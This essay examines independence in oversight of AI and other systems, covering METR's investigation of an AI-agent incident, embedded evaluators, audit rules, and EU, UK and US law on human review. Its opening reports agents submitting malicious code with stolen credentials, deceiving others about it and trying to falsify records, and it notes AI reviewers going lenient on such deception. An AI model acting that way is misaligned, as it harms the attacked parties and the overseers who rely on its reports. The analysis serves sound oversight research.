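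The investigation was weakest on managerial independence. The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so readers can learn almost nothing from METR about whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called a month earlier for investigations into how such behaviour arises from training, but this too was out of scope.

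The restrictions on publication seem to have mattered less. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, and the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. But METR also acknowledges a subtler influence, which didn't require payment. It depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations affected some of its judgements in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

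OpenAI also supplied all the main evidence. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected. After they pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set of 1,196. To test how complete the evidence was, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check was sensible and would have exposed a careless selection, but OpenAI also supplied the list of messages.

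The analysis had a technical weakness that was hard to avoid. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It accounted for only roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but a model may be lenient about behaviour that it would be inclined to repeat. In an example from METR's report discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a misleading description. The AI that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first AI had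 perhaps been too harsh, because the attacking agent had approval from other agents. METR saw no evidence that either AI had understated the deception on purpose.

Some of those readers refused to call the investigation independent. One argued that OpenAI's power to redact, and to leave METR out of the next investigation, would disqualify a report in any other industry. Others replied that the report was far better than having only OpenAI's account. Both points are fair. METR's report is good evidence for what it found, such as the message board and the agents' attempts to falsify their records. But it doesn't discuss OpenAI's safeguards, and that omission isn't evidence that they were adequate.

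### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A common objection to outside checkers is that they know too little. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI's staff could have corrected them on the first day if anyone had known to ask.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed to solve this problem with embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing access to a laboratory, much like its employees. They would verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry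 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such evaluators could compare what a company claims with what its engineers do every day, which three visitors with six days and seven questions cannot do.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

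Other evaluators are less free to publish damaging findings. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators come fairly close to a definition of organisational independence. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, evaluators must own no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. They also need expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The criteria don't address who selects the evaluators, and NDTV reports that experts have raised concerns about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. An evaluator with no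 shares and no fee might still soften a finding to be invited back.

Access has drawbacks for the evaluator as well. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The rule protects confidential information, but it also excludes people who might have noticed a mistake. After months among a laboratory's own risk assessors, the team may come to look for problems in the same places and miss the same ones, which would also reduce its error independence.

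Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that this comparison counts against Anthropic. He says banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while six people will struggle just to keep up with a laboratory's documents. Bank supervisors also differ in that they work for a public authority, so a bank can't remove them over a report it dislikes.

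This suggests that access and independence conflict mainly when the laboratory grants access as a favour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes that legislation should cover auditing and embedded evaluators. If a law gave evaluators a right of entry and had a public body appoint them, they could have an insider's knowledge without needing the laboratory's goodwill. They could still grow too close to the staff, but rotating evaluators would reduce that risk. It would also help if a second group, which had never worked at the laboratory, reanalysed part of the evidence before reading the first group's conclusions.

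### Building in distrust

Even with good rules, some checkers will be lazy, frightened or wrong. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux notes that human overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and he looks to democratic theory for a remedy. Democracies make officials stand for election, divide their powers and let courts review what they do, so that government doesn't rely on officials being honest and wise.

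Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this tradition. Overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers and work transparently. People should also be able to challenge overseers' decisions and hold the overseers to account.

The benefits agency could adopt several of these measures at little cost. It could require a written reason, signed by two people, whenever someone removes a finding from an audit report. It could also appoint its auditor for three years, preferably without renewal, because an auditor who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the agency in the final year. The drawback is that each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning.

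Requiring two people to sign off on a decision makes it harder for one frightened manager to suppress a finding, but two people don't necessarily catch more errors than one, as the earlier example of a panel of three officials showed.

This approach doesn't require an endless series of overseers, each watching the one below, because checkers can watch each other. At the agency, an official could check the system's refusals, and an outside auditor could check a sample of the official's decisions. A claimant who thought both were wrong could take the agency to court, where her lawyer could question the auditor about how he chose the sample and who paid him.

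## Independence as all-or-nothing or a matter of degree

In American financial auditing, an accounting firm is either independent of its client or it isn't. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, the firm is not independent if a member of the audit team owns even one share in the client. It is also not independent if its fee depends on the result, or if it keeps the client's books and would therefore be auditing its own work. Nobody has to show that the share or the fee affected the audit.

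For situations outside this list, the SEC considers whether the auditor can judge impartially and whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think so. The profession's international code of ethics likewise requires both independence of mind and independence in appearance. An auditor whose husband is the client's finance director may be honest, but investors can't know that, so she fails the test of appearance.

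### Why auditors use bright lines

A rule against owning shares in a client is easy to enforce, because an investigator can find a forbidden investment by comparing a list of clients with a list of shareholdings. In January 2000 the SEC published an outside review of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose partners and staff had reported more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules. It would be much harder to count the auditors who had become slightly too sympathetic to a client.

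Bright-line rules also help the public to trust an audit. The US Supreme Court reasoned in 1984 that people's faith in company accounts depends on their seeing the auditor as an independent professional. Most investors never see the audit files, so they need a sign of independence they can recognise from outside.

Another argument for strict rules is that they are harder to erode gradually. Few auditors set out to approve false accounts. The psychologist Don Moore and three co-authors argued in 2006 that small accommodations build up over the years until the client's view seems reasonable, a process they called "moral seduction". In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Each new contract might have looked harmless beside the existing ones. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress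 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

But a bright-line rule can exclude the wrong people. It disqualifies an honest auditor who owns one share in the client and accepts one who badly wants the client to hire her again next year. It also covers only organisational independence, so it does not address errors that an auditor shares with the system she audits.

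### Rules that scale with the stakes

Engineers have long treated independence as a matter of degree. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, has four levels, and systems that must remove more risk belong to higher ones. Someone has to assess whether each system is safe, and the level determines the minimum distance between that assessor and the people who did the work:

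- At level 1, the assessor must be a different person with no direct responsibility for the work.
- At level 2, a different person is enough for a familiar design, but a new or complex one may need a separate department.
- At level 3, the minimum is a separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is new or complex.
- At level 4, only a separate organisation will do, though it can belong to the same company if it has its own management and resources.

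The Canadian government scales its checks on automated decisions in a similar way. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a department's answers to a questionnaire and uses the score to place the project at one of four impact levels. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the effects of decisions tend to be brief and reversible at level 1 and irreversible at level 4. The system may decide alone at the lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the higher ones.

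The level also determines how many outside experts review the system before its launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, level 1 projects need no review, levels 2 and 3 need at least one expert, and level 4 needs at least two, who must produce at least two independent reports. The rule on conflicts of interest is closer to the accountants' approach. Experts must disclose any "real, apparent or potential" conflict, and the department can't hire anyone whose conflict can't be mitigated. Payment for the review counts as a possible conflict, but it doesn't automatically disqualify the expert.

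Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the "degree of independent verification" that lawyers owe a client when they use generative AI depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already checked the AI's summaries of a smaller set against the originals and found them accurate.

This is sensible, but it gives less protection than it may seem to. If the lawyer tests 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 60 bad summaries in 1,000. The opinion also lets lawyers verify less when they have good experience with a tool. An article in the National Law Review objects that this is inconsistent with the opinion's own description of the technology as changing quickly, since experience with one version may not apply to the next.

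American bank regulators have recently made their own standard for independence more flexible. SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, said that the people who validate a bank's statistical models should generally have no part in building or using them and no stake in the outcome. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends reviewers with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", expertise and enough influence to bring about changes. It states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk management.

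An accountant might see this as the erosion of independence that strict rules are meant to prevent. The new guidance is not enforceable, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. However, SR 11-7 had already treated independence as a means to good validation rather than an end. The new guidance also tells banks to consider whether several of their models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, and this addresses a risk of shared errors that a rule on shareholdings would not cover.

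Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The levels tell readers how much they can conclude from an audit, and the auditor's independence has to increase with them:

| Level | What the auditors do | Independence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks and largely trust the company's statements | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
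| 2 | Spend months gathering direct evidence about systems and practices | Waiting periods for staff who move between company and auditor, and income from several clients |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | No dependence on one client's fees, and no consulting for the company |
| 4 | Look for deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections | Several separately selected teams with no shared dependencies |

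Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the two highest levels, which were not yet feasible when they wrote, could cost several million dollars a year.

Their scale mentions shared dependencies between the audit teams only at its highest level, although it would take little effort to require auditors at every level to disclose which AI tools they used.

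### When more independence confirms less

The assumption behind these scales is that a more independent check is better, other things being equal. Philosophers of science similarly hold that evidence from more varied sources confirms a hypothesis more strongly, a view called the variety-of-evidence thesis. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this thesis has exceptions.

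Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a test kit has a 20% chance of working. A working kit is always right, while a broken one gives a positive result one time in five, at random, whether or not the patient is ill. If a single kit gives a patient two positive results, the chance that she has the disease is 45%. If two unrelated kits give her one positive result each, the chance is 36%. A broken kit would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repeated result is evidence that the kit works, in which case both results are right. When the kits are unrelated, evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

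More generally, let *r* be the chance that a kit works and *a* the chance that a broken one gives a positive result. Two positives from one kit are stronger evidence than one from each of two kits if

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > ½

So repeating a test with the same kit is better than using two unrelated kits only when the kits are probably broken and broken kits rarely give positives. If each kit had a 60% chance of working, two positives from one kit would mean an 81% chance of disease, compared with 89% for one positive from each of two unrelated kits.

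François Claveau objected in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. A broken kit might react to something in a particular patient's blood and give her the same wrong result every time. A second positive from that kit would add nothing, and the chance of disease would be 20%, below the 36% for unrelated kits. An AI system that always misreads one payslip design is unreliable in this way.

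Claveau also considered partly independent sources and found that more independence doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. For example, two test kits from the same factory might either both work or both be broken, but react to different things in the blood when broken. Two positives from these kits would give a 45% chance of disease, again higher than for unrelated kits.

Unrelated kits still let the fewest false positives through, even though their agreement is weaker evidence. Out of 1,000 healthy patients, about 160 would get two positives from a single biased kit, 32 from two kits made in the same factory, and 26 from two unrelated kits. However, unrelated kits would also confirm the disease in only 13% of the patients who have it, compared with 23% for kits from the same factory. An agency that wants to prevent wrongful refusals should therefore count the errors that get past a check,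 as well as consider how convincing the check's agreement with the system is.

### Five checks on a refusal

Suppose the benefits agency is choosing between five checks on its AI system's refusals. It could run the same model again, or ask another vendor's model to assess the claim from the file. It could give the file to a colleague who has seen the system's decision letter, or to a colleague who hasn't. A simple program could compare the income figure with the employer's report to the tax office. Each colleague would have 15 minutes, and the agency would compare every fresh assessment with the system's decision.

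The table gives reasonable expectations, not measurements, of whether each check would catch four different errors.

| Check | A wage misread once by chance | A payslip design the system always misreads | A rent increase missed on one page of a 300-page file | A correct refusal with the wrong reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | No |
| Another vendor's model | Likely | Possible | Likely | No |
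| Colleague who saw the letter | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Colleague who did not | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | No |
| Record check | Likely | Likely | No | No |

The colleague who hasn't seen the letter is better placed to catch the misread payslip, because the system's figure can't influence him. But if he also decides to refuse, the agency will see two matching refusals and never learn that the letter gives the wrong reason. Only the colleague who reads the letter can notice that error. The other vendor's model is the best choice for the long file, since neither colleague can read 300 pages in 15 minutes. The record check works better than that model for the payslip design but has no information about rent.

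So no single scale of independence can rank these checks for every error. Some comparisons hold in every column. For example, another vendor's model is at least as good as the same model, as long as it is about equally capable. But the agency can't rank all five checks without deciding which errors matter most.

The all-or-nothing view classifies the checks in the same table poorly. If an independent check must share nothing with the system, none of the five qualifies, because even the employer's report may contain the same mistake as the payslip. If it only has to come from outside the agency, another vendor's model qualifies and the colleague who hasn't seen the letter doesn't, although he is more likely to find the misread payslip. Combining checks would help the agency more than labelling each one independent or not. For example, it could use the other vendor's model for long files, the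 record check for wages, and a colleague to compare each letter with the rules.

### A minimum on a graded scale

The two views can be combined by measuring the degree of independence in several respects and then setting a required minimum. Ghanem partly does this in a framework for AI in software security, where an AI checker can justify giving a system more autonomy only if its coincident-failure ratio with that system is acceptably close to 1. Ghanem leaves the exact limit to a named person who answers for the system. This flexibility suits organisations with different risks but, as Ghanem admits, makes them harder to compare.

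The minimum should apply to the errors that a check catches, because a reviewer who approves everything would meet a limit on the ratio alone. A check is *effectively independent* of a system for a particular kind of error if it is likely enough to catch that error even when the system is confidently wrong.

The system's confidence matters because an average can hide the most dangerous cases. In the earlier example, the official caught 240 of the system's 500 errors, or 48%. Suppose the system had marked 300 of those errors as doubtful and presented the other 200 as certain, and she caught 210 of the doubtful ones but only 30 of the certain ones. She would then have caught only 15% of the confident errors, which have no on-screen warning to help her find them.

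The threshold for "likely enough" depends on the harm. If the agency decides that no more than 20 confident errors in 10,000 claims may get through, a check has to catch 180 of the 200, or 90%. If the errors were easy to reverse and did little damage, the agency might accept 100, and a check that caught half would be enough.

Catching an error includes reporting it. An official who objected to every decision would catch every error, so the check must also let most correct decisions through.

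Bright lines are still necessary under this definition. The agency can plant errors to test whether an official notices them, but it can't easily test whether an auditor would soften a finding to keep a contract. It makes sense to measure shared errors and to ban the most serious conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues similarly would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs, because many experts in the field own such shares. They also consider a company's internal audit department too close to the company to count as independent at all.

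Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the vendor's name is a poor guide to shared errors. Ghanem suggests measuring the ratio for many pairs of models to see whether the vendor's name explains most of the differences. If it did, a simple label might be enough for shared errors too, and a rule that the checker must come from another company would save a lot of testing.

### Arbitrary limits and gamed measurements

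Any numerical threshold can seem arbitrary. In Canada, a project that scores 75% on the questionnaire needs one expert reviewer, while one that scores 76% needs two. Brundage and colleagues are unsure how much of an auditor's income may come from a single client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but to stay below 15% an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size, and few companies develop frontier AI. The group therefore suggests that AI auditing may need a higher limit, although auditors could also find clients elsewhere. A higher limit would be easier to meet, but it wouldn't make an auditor any less afraid of losing its largest client.

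Bright lines are arbitrary too. An auditor who directly owns a single share in a client disqualifies the firm, while a much larger stake held through an index fund may not. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is somewhat arbitrary, since 48 would do about as well, but it is better than telling drivers to go at a sensible speed. A rule that measures the wrong thing would be a more serious problem, such as one that requires a minimum number of reviewers when they all see the same summary.

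Measurements are also uncertain near the limit. If an official catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her estimated rate is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The rule therefore has to assign the burden of proof. When a refusal could make people lose their homes, the agency should have to show that the check is good enough. Catching all 29 planted errors in a test would be reasonable evidence of a rate above 90%, provided the planted errors resemble those the system makes with high confidence.

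People can also cheat on measurements. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An agency could cheat similarly by telling officials which week contains the planted errors, or by testing its check on several kinds of error and publishing only the best result. To prevent this, the rule should specify in advance which kinds of error to plant, and somebody with no stake in the result should run the test. A strict rule, like the ban on accountants owning shares in companies they audit, would be appropriate for that person.

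But strict rules alone don't prevent cheating. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lead auditor with no conflicts could serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

Canada's directive has a weakness of this kind at the bottom of its scale. A department fills in its own questionnaire, and the outside expert's first task is to check whether the resulting impact level is correct. But level 1 projects don't need an expert, so if a department understates its system's effects enough to reach level 1, nobody outside has to check its answers. The government could make understating the effects riskier for departments by having experts review a random sample of level 1 projects.

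## What the law requires at the decision point

A law that calls for human review may require only that someone be able to check an AI output, or it may require someone to check it. It may also require the check to be independent of the system's recommendation, for instance, or of another reviewer's opinion. Some rules that sound strict require none of this. For example, Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its higher impact levels, but an official can formally meet that requirement by signing whatever the system recommends.

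### The EU AI Act's general duties

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, who develop high-risk systems, and deployers, who use them. Article 14 is mostly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026), people must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

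Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output and to stop the system.

The list doesn't include verifying an output. The official at the fictional benefits agency who sees only the system's summary could have all the listed abilities and still sign the refusal based on the misread payslip.

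A lawyer for the claimant could argue that the Article implicitly requires more. Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the agency knows that misread documents cause wrongful refusals, an overseer who can't open the documents can do almost nothing about that risk, so her oversight is hardly "effective". The agency's lawyer could reply that another article already deals with accuracy, and that legislators expressly required verification where they wanted it, as they did for biometric identification in Article 14(5). The claimant seems to have the better argument where the payslip is already in the agency's files, because giving the official access would cost little. The argument is weaker where the evidence would be expensive to obtain.

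The provision on automation bias asks for very little, since flawed recommendations misled even the specially trained physicians in Pakistan.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the provider's instructions for use. A duty to verify can therefore arise from the instructions even though Article 14 doesn't contain one. If the instructions call for comparing every refusal with the original documents, the agency must do so. Providers have a reason to include such a requirement, since it places no burden on them and makes it easier to blame the agency for errors. But if the instructions don't include one, the agency could appoint a well-trained official with full authority and give her 300 refusals a day to review. "Support" might be read to include enough time, though the Article doesn't mention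 time.

Deployers must also monitor how the system performs and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties are mainly about checking the system as a whole.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, conclude that the Act only partly achieves what human oversight is supposed to do for fairness. They criticise how it divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long it should last. They also warn that explanations and transparency can lead people to rely too much on a system.

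Article 86 gives the claimant her own right to ask the agency to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. If the answer includes an income of €1,900, she will recognise the error at once and can send in the payslip. She is well placed to check the decision because she has her own evidence and a strong reason to use it, but by then the agency has already refused her.

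None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The Omnibus of 2026, a law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III but did not change the wording of Article 14. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

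Technical standards may settle some of the open questions before then. The Act presumes that a provider who follows an officially recognised European standard meets the requirements the standard covers, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Corrêa and colleagues mention that the International Organization for Standardization is also preparing guidelines on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for organisations of every type. A standard would make many more decisions verifiable if it required a link from each decisive fact to its source document, but would add little if it only required providers to display a warning about automation bias.

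### What "separately" means

Article 14(5) is the only part of Article 14 that makes somebody check each case. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. (The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.)

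"Separately" could mean that two people must each record a confirmation, even if the second can see what the first decided. It could also mean that each must reach a conclusion without knowing the other's. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, points towards the first, weaker reading. Under it, both people can belong to the same organisation, one of them can be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of the two verifications may be sufficient proof. The recital also states that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays.

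The purpose of the rule favours the stronger reading. If a second signature from someone who knows the first answer were enough, the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match in the Mayfield case would have satisfied the rule. Hiding the first reviewer's answer would also cause hardly any delay, since both reviewers could work at the same time. The software would only need to hold back each result until the other reviewer had finished.

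Even then, the same lookalike can fool both reviewers. Suppose 20% of the system's false matches are near-doubles of the person sought, and each reviewer wrongly accepts 90% of these but only 15% of the rest. Each reviewer then accepts 30% of all false matches. Both accept the same false match 18% of the time, twice the 9% expected if their errors were independent, because both are much more likely to accept near-doubles.

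The reviewers also know what the system concluded, because they have to confirm it. The deployer could reduce the system's influence by showing them the camera photograph alongside several similar faces, without indicating which one the system chose. To tell the person from a near-double, though, they need evidence other than the face, such as the person's height or where he was at the time. Article 14(5) doesn't specify what the reviewers must look at, so two careful comparisons of the same two photographs would satisfy it.

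The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers two verifications disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to deportation or wrongful arrest, and has led to several wrongful arrests in the United States. A legislature could reasonably waive the rule when officers have seconds to find a kidnapped child in a crowd. It would have much less reason to waive it for a search of old footage, where an extra ten minutes would rarely matter.

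Under Article 26, police who use a system to identify someone in recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for that person based solely on the system's output, even if national law has waived the two-person rule. A long-standing question in data-protection law is whether a decision is still based "solely" on the output if one officer has glanced at the match.

### When a human signature doesn't count

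Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

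Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having someone sign each decision. If a person routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. Human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data.

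This last point comes closer to requiring verification than anything in Article 14(4) of the AI Act. An official who has seen only the summary has not considered the payslip, which is clearly relevant. Under the guidelines, her signature would probably not take the refusal outside Article 22, even if she read the summary carefully.

The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led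 banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would also have had trouble getting an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person, but "draws strongly" is difficult to apply because, as with VioGén, a high agreement rate doesn't show whether the bank's staff check the score or copy it. A better test would be to ask what an employee would have done if the score had been wrong but the applicant's bank statements had been the same. An employee who had assessed the statements would often have noticed the error.

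If a court applied the same reasoning to the benefits agency, the agency could let the official work from the documents, so that she actually makes the decision. Or it could accept that the system decides, provided that a law authorises this and gives claimants suitable safeguards. Under the second option, nobody has to verify a refusal before it takes effect, but someone must be able to re-examine it if the claimant objects. Article 22 therefore gives more support to keeping decisions verifiable than to verifying them all.

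### Checking every match by hand

The EU's law on passenger records is stricter. Airlines send booking data to a police unit in each member state, which automatically compares it with databases and risk criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The 2016 directive that set up the system requires a person to review every positive match individually "by non-automated means" before the authorities act on it.

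In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive in a case brought by the Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains, but interpreted it narrowly. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 human review had found that at least five out of every six passengers flagged by the automated comparison were false positives. Human review is easy to justify when the automated system wrongly flags so many people.

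The Court also required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for confirming a match. Reviewers must keep records, and the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result when it differs from the system's. The Court excluded self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human intervention. It was also concerned that passengers couldn't effectively challenge a result in court if nobody could find out why the program had flagged them.

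So this rule requires both that someone can check a match and that someone does. Corrêa and colleagues read this judgment and the SCHUFA judgment as linking human intervention with fairness. However, requiring non-automated review is a crude way to secure independence. It would rule out a second AI system even if tests showed that it caught more errors than an officer, and it would accept an officer who trusted the first system completely.

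How much the officer can check depends on the kind of match. If the system has matched a passenger's name with a wanted person's, the officer can compare their dates of birth. If it has flagged the passenger for booking late and taking an unusual route, those facts may be accurate, and the officer has to judge whether they are suspicious with little to check that judgement against.

Only positive matches need a review, so nobody has to recheck the many passengers the system clears each year, who presumably include some dangerous ones. This is sensible if the purpose is to protect people from wrongful suspicion. A benefits agency that followed the same principle would have officials check its refusals but not its grants.

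### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether its staff's involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

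The Act puts the word "meaningful" into the statute, but organisations no longer need a contract, consent or an authorising law to automate most significant decisions. They must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records, so a British agency would have less freedom to automate decisions on disability benefits than on housing benefits.

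Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had described in its guidance on AI and data protection what meaningful involvement means. Under that guidance, reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh and interpret it, and have the authority and competence to go against it. They should consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. An official following this guidance would read the payslips and might phone the employer about the one that looked odd. The phone call would be the better check if the payslip itself was wrong.

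But an organisation only needs to meet that standard if it wants to say that a person took part in the decision. A lender that finds this too expensive can let its software refuse loans, then offer a review to anyone who asks for one. If the software wrongly refuses 500 people and a tenth of them ask for a review, 450 wrong refusals will stand even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. People with little time, poor English or no lawyer are probably less likely to ask, so the safeguard may miss those who need it most.

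### Medical software in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that support clinicians' decisions. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for them, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

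Suppose a program recommends halving the dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are failing. If the program shows the blood test it used and the prescribing guideline it followed, the doctor can look up the guideline and find the test in the patient's record, so she would notice if the program had used another patient's result. If the program shows only a risk score of 0.83, she has nothing to review.

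In guidance last revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which patient data it needs, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in validation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions meets the conditions for the exemption, because a clinician with seconds to act can't review the basis for a recommendation. Since the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as they meet the other conditions.

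The exemption doesn't require the doctor to review the basis for a recommendation. It depends on what the developer makes possible and intends, so a busy doctor who accepts every recommendation doesn't turn the program into a regulated device. The word "independently" also doesn't restrict who employs her or require her to form her own view before she sees the recommendation.

A program that fails the test can still be legal, but its maker has to comply with the rules for medical devices, which usually means that the FDA examines evidence of its safety and performance before it goes on sale. The statute in effect requires either that the clinician can check the individual recommendation or that the regulator oversees the product as a whole. An AI tool that reads X-rays always needs the regulator's oversight, and the FDA can allow its sale even if no radiologist can tell why it marked a particular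 shadow.

This is a reasonable exchange for a tool that performs far better than people at something they can't verify. It works less well for ordinary factual errors. A regulator's tests might show that a program uses the wrong patient's blood test once in 5,000 cases, but they can't help the patient in that one case. A hospital could ask for both protections.

### Verifying a target

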